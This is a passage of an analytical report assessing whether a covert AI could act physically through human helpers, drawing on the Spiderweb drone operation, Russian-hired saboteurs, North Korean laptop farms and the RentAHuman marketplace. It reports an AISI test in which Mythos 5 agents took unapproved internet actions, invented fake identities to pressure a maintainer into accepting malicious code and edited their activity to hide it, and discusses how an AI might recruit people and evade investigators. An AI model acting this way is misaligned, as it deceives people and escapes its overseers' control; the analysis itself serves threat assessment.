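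Of the jobs done by people who knew about the operation, piloting is the one software could most easily take over, because the pilots already worked remotely. Spiderweb provides no evidence that a program would have flown the drones well. The SBU used some of its best combat pilots and had them train for months.

Assembly is much harder to replace. Espreso reports that the couple put the drones together themselves, following instructions from Ukrainian specialists. An AI with the right expertise might be able to give those instructions, but the couple also did the physical work, with explosives in front of them. The driver believed the wildlife story because he had not noticed any explosives. Anyone assembling armed drones would know that they were weapons, even if he was wrong about who wanted them and why. He would also have to keep quiet about it for months.

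A state supplied the weapons. Zelensky said Ukraine used only weapons it had made itself. An actor with no arsenal would have needed to obtain weapons before it could deceive a driver into carrying them.

An AI would not need to escape across a border, but its human helpers might. Authorities in the Irkutsk region published a wanted notice for Timofeyev on 2 June, the day after the attack. By then he had left, and Maliuk says that the organisers are now safe outside Russia with new identities. Ukraine gave the couple the kind of refuge that the Islamic State's chief drone buyer had in Raqqa. A covert AI could promise a helper money but could hardly promise him refuge in another country. Someone who expects to be identified within a day has a strong reason to refuse the job or report the offer. If the police caught such a helper, he could also tell them how he received his instructions, whereas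 the drivers could only lead them to Timofeyev.

### How far deception carried the operation

The drivers' part in Spiderweb supports the view that deception can get an attacker through the stage at which he is most exposed. The trucks travelled long distances on public roads, in one case about a thousand miles, and any policeman could have stopped them. A driver who knew nothing of the plot would have had nothing to hide or confess. Ryumin's wife remembers that his travel documents were in order and that the job seemed ordinary. Forces News reports that the SBU first planned to move the drones through a network of its own agents, but dropped the plan because the damage would have been too small. It therefore had people it could trust with the secret, but still chose ordinary hauliers for the larger attack. Four of the five loads reached their destinations.

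Transport was the most exposed stage if exposure means the risk of meeting a policeman by chance, but the trucks set off only in late May. The warehouse and office had to escape notice for much longer, and Maliuk says they were practically next door to the FSB's local headquarters. The people working there depended on their own discretion, which the FSB had already tested for three hours, and deceiving the drivers did nothing to protect them.

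Using drivers who did not know the purpose also slowed the operation. The SBU had wanted to attack before 9 May. Maliuk blames the drivers for the delay, saying that they went on a drinking binge at Easter, could not be reached for weeks, and then took a week off for the May holidays. He may be joking at Russia's expense, and the families' account of worn-out trucks and long repairs suggests that drink may not have been the only problem. A man who thinks he is delivering a house also has no reason to treat the date as urgent, and Ryumin was so fed up with his truck that he was talking about leaving. The SBU could tolerate a month's delay, but for a covert AI, another month would give its developers more time to notice what it was doing.

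The fifth truck shows a more serious limit. Pytikov was driving towards an air base in the Amur region, in Russia's Far East, when something went wrong with his load. Espreso reports that SBU staff tried to instruct him remotely and that he stopped responding. In a roadside video, a man enters the smoking trailer holding something red, and then there is an explosion. Pytikov's friend recognised him in the footage and wondered whether he had gone in with a fire extinguisher. Pytikov died and the fifth attack failed. His employers had not told him what was in the trailer, so he could not judge the danger, and someone who knew might have stayed out.

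These two emergencies are a fair test of what an AI could do from a distance. When the other driver found the drones, the SBU needed someone he trusted to tell him a plausible lie. An AI might fill that role if it had been paying him for two months. When Pytikov's load developed a fault, the SBU needed someone on the spot who understood the danger, since its specialists in Kyiv were as unable to reach into the trailer as an AI would have been.

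On balance, Spiderweb better supports the view that deception worked because trained and loyal people handled the work before and after the drivers' part. The Timofeyevs prepared the loads, pilots flew the drones, and the SBU supplied the weapons and a way out. This gives the sceptic only limited support, however, because very few people inside Russia seem to have known about the plan. The published accounts describe two, and Russian investigators have named one more suspect. The operation still needed members, but deception may have reduced that need from a whole transport network to a married couple.

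A covert AI would then depend heavily on finding one or two such people. The SBU could appeal to a national cause, bring candidates to a safe city and test them in person. An AI would more likely be choosing among strangers who wanted money, and each one it approached might go to the police.

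## Strangers recruited online for sabotage in Europe

European governments say that since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia's intelligence services have used messaging apps to hire strangers to start fires, photograph targets, carry parcels and deface buildings. The organiser stays abroad, pays by the task and may never meet the recruit. Associated Press' *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign* reports that Vladimir Putin's spokesman denies any Russian connection with the campaign. A covert AI would probably also have to find strangers who will do illegal work for money.

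These recruits are the closest human parallel to an AI that cannot act physically, because Russia had lost many of the people who used to do such work. European countries expelled large numbers of its spies after it invaded Ukraine. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) paper that draws on a November 2025 workshop, treats online recruitment as a response to that loss. The Ukrainian service behind Spiderweb also used outsiders to drive its trucks, but it had an agent in the drivers' city to hire and pay them.

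### What the counts include

*More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including foiled plots, and 172 perpetrators. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, published the paper and compiled the list with the think tank GLOBSEC. Associated Press had counted a similar number of incidents, 145, by December 2025, but its list has a different scope. It includes only incidents that Western officials link to Russia, its proxies or Belarus, and it counts cyberattacks and propaganda as well as fires.

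The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, accepts weaker proof but covers a narrower set of targets. Its *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025) concentrates on infrastructure, and StratNews Global reports that the dataset includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. The table takes the IISS figures from *How Russia is waging a shadow war against the West*, an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, and takes the figures of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, from RUSI.

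| Count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IISS: suspected and confirmed sabotage | 6 | 13 | 44 |
| CSIS: arson and serious sabotage | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Associated Press: arson and explosives plots | not given | 1 | 26 |

All three counts rise steeply in 2024, but the Associated Press lists only six arson and explosives plots for 2025. Intelligence officials told the AP that Moscow had probably paused the campaign around the turn of the year to please the new Trump administration, and that it had since resumed. Slow attribution may also explain part of the drop, since 20 of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its latest update had happened in 2024.

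### The people who take the jobs

About 95 percent of the people in ICCT's dataset had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Eleven were under 18, the youngest 16, and another fourteen were between 18 and 21. The largest group was people with roots in former Soviet states, most commonly Ukrainians. Most people in that group were in their thirties to fifties, and many were out of work or in debt. Forty-four of the 172, or 26 percent, had a criminal record, for offences ranging from petty crime to murder. Organisers evidently do not need criminal contacts, since most of the people who took these jobs had no known record.

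The pay is low. Participants in RUSI's workshop described payments of a few hundred to a few thousand euros, with offers as low as a few dollars for graffiti and as high as $10,000 for crimes as serious as murder. Recruits often do not get what the organiser promised. A teenager who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 received a used car but not the €10,000 he expected.

ICCT does not say how many of the 172 knew whom they were working for. It says that all but one of the 26 people it identified as having clear pro-Kremlin views knew. Many of the youngest recruits did not know who the real client was. After one hired arsonist failed, Russian handlers used a white supremacist chat group to offer a bounty for the same house, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. Anyone who accepted would at least have known that he was committing a crime, whereas the Spiderweb drivers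 thought their job was legal.

The word "strangers" is also only partly accurate. Roughly 90 percent of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, and friends played a crucial part in recruiting young people. ICCT often found that refugees from occupied parts of Ukraine were first approached by someone they had known before the war. An AI would have no old acquaintances, but it might need to recruit only one person, who could then bring in friends.

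### The fire in Leyton

A fire at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, on 20 March 2024 shows how such a chain of friends forms. The businesses there sent goods to Ukraine, including satellite equipment and humanitarian aid. The fullest account is the judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025). She found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company by then under state control, commissioned the attack.

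Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old cocaine dealer from Leicestershire, had joined a Wagner channel on the messaging app Telegram in June 2023. Two anonymous accounts there offered him money for "missions". According to the judge, Earl offered the Leyton job to Jake Reeves, an online contact who worked at Gatwick airport, on 20 March, the day of the fire. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a friend from college, who brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother. Rose started the fire before midnight while Mensah filmed it and streamed the video to Earl.

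Sixty firefighters with eight engines fought the fire, which did about £1.3 million of damage. A lorry driver in his cab beside the warehouse tried to put it out, and people had to leave the flats nearby, but nobody was hurt.

| Person and age at the time | Part played | Knew it was for Russia? | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl, 20 | Took the job from the Wagner accounts and passed it on | Yes | 17 years |
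| Jake Reeves, 22 | Recruited Mensah | Not until afterwards | 12 years |
| Nii Mensah, 21 | Recruited Rose and Asmena, filmed the fire | Not until afterwards | 9 years |
| Jakeem Rose, 21 | Started the fire | Not until afterwards | 8 years, plus 10 months for carrying a knife |
| Ugnius Asmena, 19 | Found the driver and waited in the car | Not until afterwards | 7 years |
| Ashton Evans, 19 | Bought drugs from Earl, and kept quiet about a later plot | Yes | 9 years |

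The prison sentences for Earl and Evans also cover drug offences, and those for Earl and Reeves cover a second Wagner job, a plan to attack a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a Russian dissident. The jury acquitted the driver.

Four of the five men behind the fire therefore did not know its purpose. Their lawyers argued that the judge should not treat their crime as terrorist-connected. She disagreed, comparing them to a burglar paid to steal a locked case, who takes the risk of what is inside. But because of their ignorance, she let the terrorist connection add less to their sentences. ICCT puts Earl's group among its "believers", people who knowingly act for Russia out of conviction. That does not fit the findings on the other four, and the judge thought that even Earl's main motive was greed. If ICCT classified other groups the same way, its 26 believers may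 include people who knew much less than their leaders.

### What went wrong

The men left much evidence. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*, cameras recorded Mensah and Rose climbing a wall and setting the fire. Traffic cameras and phone records showed their journey in a car registered to the driver. Rose dropped a knife that carried his DNA, and police recovered Mensah's film. Earl had told Evans to delete their messages, but detectives took 56 gigabytes of data from Earl's phone, including records of his contact with Wagner.

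Local officers handled the fire at first. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London* says that counter-terrorism detectives took over once the police learned of an arson attack on the same company's warehouse in Madrid. They arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the Leyton fire, and Reeves and Mensah the following week, but did not arrest Rose and Asmena until August. Camera footage might well have been enough to convict the arsonists anyway. But the detectives who connected the Leyton fire to Russia took the case only because of the Madrid fire, a clue they would not have had if the client had wanted only one job done.

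Wagner was not happy with the work either. BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK* reports that Earl was due £9,000 but got less because he had gone ahead early, without his handler's approval. Earl told a psychiatrist he received 5,000 euros. Reeves said he was to get £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. If both were telling the truth, they were promised a total of about three times the £9,000 Earl was due. There is no evidence that Mensah was paid. For the next fire, the handler insisted on approving the time and place in advance.

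None of the unpaid men went to the police, and they could not have reported the client without admitting to arson. Reeves and Mensah chased Earl for the money for weeks, and both were willing to consider more work after learning who was behind the arson. The surviving Spiderweb drivers, who believed they had done nothing wrong, say they rang the police at once. Criminals might therefore be safer for a covert AI to employ than innocent people, at least until police arrested one and examined his phone.

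### Cheap labour and skilled work

The handlers' complaint about Leyton is common. IISS found that the quality of the proxies fell as the campaign grew and some of their work was amateurish, according to StratNews Global. In Estonia, a hired man set fire to a restaurant, and a video showed him running away with his arm on fire. He and an accomplice reached Italy before police caught them. In Lithuania in September 2024, Russian military intelligence sent two successive pairs of men to burn equipment at the same manufacturer, and the second pair could not set it alight.

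Earl's group had nobody capable of the more difficult attack it was planning in Mayfair, and Earl asked whether Evans could put him in touch with the IRA or the Kinahans, an international crime family. Even so, someone had already filmed the two premises with some care, and the judge thought the attack would very probably have gone ahead if the police had not intervened. Amateurs may be good enough to start a fire, but they are a much worse choice for assembling and testing an aircraft.

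For some of the harder jobs, the organisers seem to have used better people or trained them in person. A group of Serbs who left pigs' heads outside mosques around Paris had reportedly been trained in Serbia first, even though the job was only vandalism. One of the men who blew up a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025 had older ties to Russian intelligence and had taken part in a failed attack on a factory in Ukraine. An AI could not train anyone in person, though it might partly make up for this by advising recruits step by step.

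One plot involved drones. In 2024 a Ukrainian man acting on the orders of Russian military intelligence dug up a cache of drone parts and explosives in a Lithuanian cemetery. Polish authorities say the plan was to arm drones for attacks in Poland, Germany and Lithuania, including at matches of that summer's European football championship. The authorities foiled the plot, but a remote organiser had already got drone parts and explosives to a recruit, which is a large part of what a covert AI would need to do. However, somebody had to obtain, pack and bury the explosives before the recruit arrived, and a state intelligence service has the staff and supplies to do that.

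### How often recruits are caught

The first edition of *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, a study by ICCT and GLOBSEC, covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. UNITED24 Media reports that 89 of them were successful and that the authorities foiled 21, or 19 percent. "Successful" can mean little more than that the attack took place, because the Associated Press found that most known acts of sabotage did minimal damage.

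ICCT's update does not give the share of recruits who were arrested, but all five of the recent incidents it highlights led to arrests. Even after the Polish railway attack, whose perpetrators crossed into Belarus, the authorities detained several other suspects, according to RUSI. But these are cases that investigators had solved well enough to blame on Russia. Suppose police catch the attackers in 30 out of 100 fires and can show a Russian connection only when they have a suspect's phone to examine. The public record would then contain 30 fires, all with arrests, and it would look as if recruits never got away. Real attributions can require less evidence, since Poland blamed Russia for the railway attack within days, but the public record is still skewed towards cases with arrests.

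ICCT's list could be missing many incidents. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and, according to ICCT, rarely identify the perpetrators. The list has only 15 incidents in Germany over four years. If Russia was behind only one in ten of the suspected attempts, that would be 32 in one year. ACLED, a conflict monitor, lists 190 events across Europe since 2022 in which it suspects Russian involvement but has no direct attribution.

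Some of those events may be ordinary crimes or accidents that nervous officials have attributed to Russia. The record also omits failures that nobody noticed, such as a recruit who kept an advance and did nothing. The data therefore support only the claim that a hired amateur runs a substantial risk of arrest, and we do not know whether that risk is nearer 20 percent or 80 percent. Even the lower figure would be a problem for a covert AI that needed several errands done. If each errand carried an independent 20 percent risk of arrest, the chance of completing five without an arrest would be about 33 percent.

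### Why the organiser stays free

The judge in the Leyton case said that the plot had exposed no Russian national to discovery or capture. This seems typical. Only one case in ICCT's dataset involved serving members of the Russian security services, and the man who trained the Serbs is still at large. RUSI's workshop heard that the authorities usually identify the accounts that pay recruits only after making arrests. Meanwhile, the organiser can hire someone else.

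Earl's Wagner handlers remained out of reach because they were in Russia. Earl also worked at a distance, using the same kind of messages that his handlers used to direct him. His barrister told the court that he never left his bedroom and never met the people he recruited. But he was in Leicestershire, where British police could reach him, and they arrested him first.

In this respect a covert AI would be more like Earl than like his handlers, though no known case tests this argument. The AI would run on computers that somebody owns. If investigators traced a recruiter's account to a commercial AI system, the developer could switch the system off on suspicion, without an extradition or a trial. The developer might also hold records of everything the system had written, which would identify its other recruits. A shared source of money could expose them too. RUSI describes three saboteurs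 in Europe whose payments all came through one broker's account.

This argument depends on investigators realising they are looking for software. Earl's phone contained messages from anonymous accounts, and the police had good reason to think a Russian was writing them. A recruit who believed he worked for gangsters or a foreign government would tell detectives so in good faith, and they might never think to ask an AI company. The argument is weaker still for an AI running on machines its developer does not control. If those machines were in a country whose government refused to help, the AI would be protected in the same way as Earl's handlers.

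A covert AI would also need a higher success rate from its recruits than Russia needs. European officials told the Associated Press that even a foiled plot benefits Moscow, because it ties up investigators in several countries. Russia can therefore tolerate recruits who make mistakes such as dropping a knife or setting themselves on fire. An AI trying to obtain a drone would gain nothing if police arrested the recruit collecting it.

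## False identities: North Korean remote workers and an AI test of 2026

Whoever hired arsonists in Europe could stay anonymous because recruits who want cash rarely ask for identification. Businesses usually want a name, and often an address and a bank account. An AI could invent any number of customers, and if names were enough, it could place each order under a different name so that no seller saw more than one order. North Korea has been doing something similar for years. Thousands of its programmers, many of them living in China and Russia, take remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented names.

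The North Korean government takes 85 to 90 percent of the workers' earnings, according to one estimate in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). The total is uncertain. Gerut (2025), in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*, cites a United Nations figure of up to $600 million a year, while the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gives $800 million.

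These workers are trying to earn wages, whereas a covert AI would be trying to obtain goods. But a remote job also usually starts with a delivery, because the employer sends the new employee a laptop and somebody has to be there to receive it.

### One house in Arizona

Christina Chapman took in many of them. She was in her forties and had at times been homeless, according to Sullivan's *From homeless to helping North Korea's weapons program*. In March 2020, someone on LinkedIn asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company, according to the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*. She worked for the programmers from October 2020 until October 2023, when agents searched her home. During that time, the programmers used 68 stolen identities and got jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's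 *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

Much of her work was manual. She stuck a note on each laptop naming the company and the supposed employee, and logged in, sometimes daily, so that a worker abroad could use the machine. She printed and posted employment forms. She forged the signatures on pay cheques and deposited the cheques in her own bank account. She also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, many of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. One worker messaged her 20 minutes before a call with his employer's technicians because the laptop would need several restarts, which he could not do remotely.

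At one point she had so much to do that she hired two assistants. In August 2023, when new employees were arriving faster than she could set up their laptops, she argued with one who wanted his done that day, ahead of others she had already made promises to.

Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved. Robert McMillan, a Wall Street Journal reporter who covered the case, told Sullivan that he had seen no evidence that she knew, but that she clearly knew she was working on a scam. Her messages support his account. In early August 2023 she asked the workers to find somebody else to fill in federal employment forms, because she could go to prison for falsifying them. Later that month she was printing false papers for another worker. Her assistants knew less than she did. When a worker needed someone to collect a badge from an aerospace company, she offered to send an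 assistant but warned him that her assistants did not know about the "borrowed identities". The client abroad therefore had a helper who knew about the fraud but perhaps not whom it served, and her own assistants may have thought the job was ordinary.

Accounts of how investigators found her differ. Sullivan writes that one of the remote workers did something suspicious and the employer complained to the FBI. Fox News says that investigators noticed dozens of remote hires giving the same Arizona address. Both may be true, since the shared address would have been easy to see once somebody was looking. But each employer saw only its own new hire. The head of the FBI's Phoenix office, Heith Janke, says in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman* that the companies expected a connection from inside the United States, and their logs showed one.

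On 24 July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison. He also ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount prosecutors say she had charged in fees. That is about 1 percent of what the scheme earned.

### What a name could not supply

Names were easy to get. According to the indictment, the workers looked up more than 1,700 Americans on one background-check website, and at least 56 of those identities appeared in the scheme. Eighty payments to another such site totaled about $800. Applying for jobs also took little effort. *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea* (Woollacott, 2026) describes five operatives applying for up to 60 jobs a day.

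The workers also reused a stolen identity. Employers submitted it to E-Verify, the government's system for checking the right to work, six times in 16 months, and reported wages of $486,728 under that name for 2022. The government's records therefore contained an anomaly, though no published account says it prompted the investigation.

Each name then needed four things that invention could not provide.

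| What an identity needed | Where it came from in Chapman's case | What an investigator could find |
|---|---|---|
| An American address | Her home, which workers gave employers as their own | Many unrelated employees in one house |
| Somewhere to keep the employer's laptop | Shelves in the same home | More than 90 laptops, labelled by hand |
| A way to collect wages | Her bank account, and accounts that others held with payment firms | Pay for several people going to one woman |
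| A person on the spot | Chapman and her two assistants | Years of messages about the work |

All four rows involve the same house, which was a choke point much like the phone shop near the Syrian border that received parcels for the Islamic State's invented company directors. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the FBI with its latest raids, says local hosts solve "physical, financial, and legal" problems for the workers, according to Help Net Security. CrowdStrike sells protection against such schemes and has reason to exaggerate them, but the court record supports it on this point.

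A false customer would need less support than the remote workers in Chapman's case did. Shops don't interview customers or file tax forms for them, and nobody has to keep a laptop running for months after a purchase. A buyer needs each address only once and could use a different one for every parcel, if it had enough people willing to take parcels in.

In another way, the case understates what false identities could do for an AI. An ordinary buyer needs money before it starts, but the North Koreans used their false identities to earn it, and employers supplied the equipment. The North Koreans are limited by how much work they can do. The FBI says they now hire freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs and even complete assignments (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). An AI that could do the programming itself would not have that problem, though it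 would still need somewhere to keep the employers' laptops, like the house in Arizona.

### The prosecutions of 2026

Chapman's case was one of the largest, but several others followed the same pattern. In November 2025, four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker pleaded guilty, according to the US Department of Justice. The table's totals for those pleas come from Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025).

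| Case | American identities | US companies | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, 2020–2023 | 68 | 309 | Over $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, about 2021–2024 | Over 80 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months, April 2026 |
| The November 2025 pleas | Over 18 | Over 136 | $2.2 million | Five guilty pleas |
| Ohio indictment, 2019 to about July 2025 | Not given | Over 70 | About $3 million | Two arrests, October 2026; not yet tried |

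The two Wangs, both from New Jersey, ran a more elaborate operation than Chapman. The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* says that Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. The pair also set up shell companies, whose bank accounts took in millions of dollars from employers. They and four other helpers received nearly $700,000, or about 14 percent of the revenue, so local help can cost more than Chapman's did.

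Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet the scheme's organisers, who included a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. A covert AI could send the kind of message that recruited Chapman, but it could not have met Wang in person.

The newest case became public in October 2026. The Ohio indictment names ten defendants based in China and two Americans, whom police have arrested. The identities of two more people remain under seal. Prosecutors say that another American ran a front company and recruited one of the two arrested Americans, but they have not charged him or explained why not. In late September, FBI agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department did not tell Greig whether the searches and the arrests were connected.

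Laptop farms may be getting smaller. Agents took more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home. In June 2025 the government announced searches of 29 suspected farms, as Gerut reports, and the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions* puts the number seized at about 200 computers, or roughly seven per farm. The Texas figure is fewer than five per home. Chapman's farm was exceptional and the counts cover different kinds of device, so this may not be a trend. If it is, the organisers lose fewer computers in each raid but have to find and pay many more people. To place 500 invented employees, they would need about six hosts like Chapman or about a hundred like those in Texas.

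On the day of the October announcement, the FBI warned that the North Korean workers increasingly pay Americans to do other physical tasks, from posting packages to appearing on camera. It says they look for people in financial trouble. They are unlikely to run out of such people, although Chapman's sentence gives anyone who has read about it a reason to hesitate.

Nearly everything the workers did in the United States passed through a few local people, but police have been slow to make use of this choke point. Chapman worked for three years before the search, the Wangs' scheme ran for about as long, and the one in the Ohio indictment allegedly lasted six. There is also no sign yet that the scheme as a whole is shrinking. The $800 million estimate is more recent than the UN's $600 million, although a difference in method could explain the gap.

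### An agent that invented its own supporters

North Korea's invented employees had real people behind them, but in July 2026 an AI agent made up people of its own accord during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to prevent misuse, to measure the models' full capabilities.

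AISI counted 19 actions on the live internet that it had not approved, spread across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine runs, about a fifth of the 43 it took part in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in a single run. The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

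In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose human maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

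Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI does not think this mistake fully explains what happened, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. According to the technical paper quoted by Willison, it is also unclear how far the agent understood that the people were real. Outsiders cannot yet check much of this. AISI declined an interview with Scientific American, and an independent review is still being planned.

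The incident is good evidence that a current model can invent people when doing so seems useful for a task, but we can infer little from it about how often one would. It is also a very limited test of procurement, because none of the fake identities needed a postal address, a bank account or someone to accept a delivery in person.

We can't infer much about shops from the maintainer's refusal either. A maintainer can read the code, so it matters little how many people seem to support it, whereas a shop sees an order for ordinary goods and usually cannot inspect the buyer's plans. Even though the maintainer was better informed than a shop would be, AISI thinks that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

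### What identity checks can stop

Paperwork checks were weak even before AI made forgery easier. The Chapman indictment alleges that her clients caused false information to reach the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times. E-Verify required a document with a photo but could not compare a driving licence photo with state records. Until August 2023, American employers generally had to inspect a new employee's papers in person. Since then, employers that use E-Verify have been able to inspect them remotely.

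AI has made this worse. According to Fortune, North Korean workers use it to build personas that can pass background checks, using real people's details. The same article cites CrowdStrike's figure that the number of companies infiltrated rose 220 percent over 12 months. That figure does not show how much AI contributed, since the workers were also becoming more experienced and using more helpers.

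Checks that require a physical body have worked better. Chapman's clients tried three times to work for US government agencies and failed each time. Two of the attempts ended after the agency asked for fingerprints. One worker never submitted any, and the other reported a death in the family and resigned. The third worker attended staff meetings, where he introduced himself and then said nothing, and the agency dismissed him within a week.

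Even in-person checks have a weakness, because the FBI now says that North Korean workers pay Americans to go through these checks for them. But the hired person has to appear in front of somebody and can later describe who hired him. A stricter check may therefore fail to keep out a false identity but still force the worker behind it to involve another witness. The payments for appearing on camera also suggest that AI-generated faces do not yet work reliably for this purpose, though a real person may simply be cheap and convenient.

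For many goods this argument hardly matters, because nobody checks the buyer's identity. The Dubai shop that sold quadcopters one at a time for cash did not need to see a passport. To buy from such a shop, an AI would need only one person with cash, not hundreds of identities. Extra names would help only by making a series of online orders look unrelated, and they would do that badly if the parcels went to the same few addresses or the money came from the same account.

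The law requires proof of identity for some goods and accounts, and each false name used to obtain them is likely to need a real person behind it. Invented identities would probably help an AI most with sellers who want a credible customer but do not ask for proof. The specialised suppliers that dropped the Islamic State's front company were sellers of this kind, but even they would have needed a delivery address.

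## AI agents that hire people: an online marketplace and a shop

Human organisers hired the drivers, arsonists and laptop hosts in the earlier cases. In 2026 AI systems began to hire people too, and outsiders have observed two cases fairly closely: RentAHuman, a website that opened in February, and Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that an AI agent called Luna has managed since April. There is no evidence in either case that an AI was hiding its aims from its owners. The two cases therefore test whether an AI can get work done through people when it has permission, which is easier than doing so covertly.

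### Half a million workers and 303 tasks

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people. A client posts a task with a description, a price and the number of workers wanted. People can post on the website, and programs can post directly, using either an API key (a code that identifies them to the site) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate, and apply for the tasks they want. The site holds the client's money in escrow and is supposed to release it when the work is done.

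Within two weeks of its launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks. Some clients wanted hundreds of workers for the same task, so the tasks offered 12,049 places, or only one for every 45 registered workers.

Clients had filled only about 0.8 to 2.4 percent of these places, a range that reflects conflicting figures in the study. They had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no worker on record. One of the researchers applied for a task that required following an Instagram page. He did so and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted his application or paid him. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients are systematically getting free work this way. The 35 tasks with no recorded worker fit that explanation, but they would also fit clients who tried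 out a new website and lost interest.

The typical task attracted 29 applications and paid $25 per worker, so a client with a small, legal job and a little money would have had little trouble finding someone to do it. Workers could do about 92 percent of the tasks remotely, however. The study counts 14 tasks that required someone to be at a particular place, but also gives their share as 8.3 percent, which would be 25 tasks. Even 25 is tiny compared with the number of people who had signed up.

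One client, an account connected through MCP, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." The offer received 31 applications.

### Software clients and what workers could know

Software posted 99 of the 303 tasks (32.7 percent), 52 with API keys and 47 through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound, because a program can also operate the website through a browser and look like a person. But the figure may overstate how many tasks autonomous AI posted, because a person can use an API key or tell an AI exactly what to post.

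The researchers looked for signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Many posts had nearly identical titles, and some included instructions to send results to an address that only a program on the client's own computer could use. These are good signs that software posted the tasks, but that software could have been an ordinary script written by a person. The study offers only suggestive evidence that any agent hired people without its owner's approval. For example, an account named after a coding assistant posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the programmer noticing.

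The share of tasks posted by software also fell quickly. Software was especially active in the launch week, but after 9 February it posted only 24.3 percent of new tasks. Some of the early activity was probably people trying out something new.

Workers could learn very little about their clients. The site's field for client type was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including every one that software had posted. Clients could change their display names, and one account used three. Task descriptions covered only the job, so someone asked to telephone an institution and confirm its opening hours could not tell why the client wanted to know. Workers on a site called RentAHuman presumably expected some clients to be AI systems, but they could not tell which ones, or who was behind them.

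### Abuse on the marketplace, and a test of screening

The two researchers separately marked each task as relevant to security or not, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes. They disagreed about 24 tasks in the first round, and treated a task as harmless if discussion did not settle it. They report a kappa of 0.86 for that round, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. This is too high, because with so few tasks marked as abusive, 24 disagreements would give a kappa nearer 0.7, which is still reasonable agreement.

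| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Example | Typical pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | Creating email accounts in bulk | $13 |
| Standing in for someone else | 4 | Attending job interviews under another person's profile | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Telephoning a public library to check its hours | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account | $1 |
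| Getting past login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes | $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a client's link | $4 |

The classes add up to 35 abusive tasks, but elsewhere the study gives the total as 51. Depending on which is right, about 12 or 17 percent of the tasks were abusive. Both shares are lower than on Freelancer.com, an ordinary hiring website, where earlier research cited by Mehta and Deshkumar found abuse in around 30 percent of jobs.

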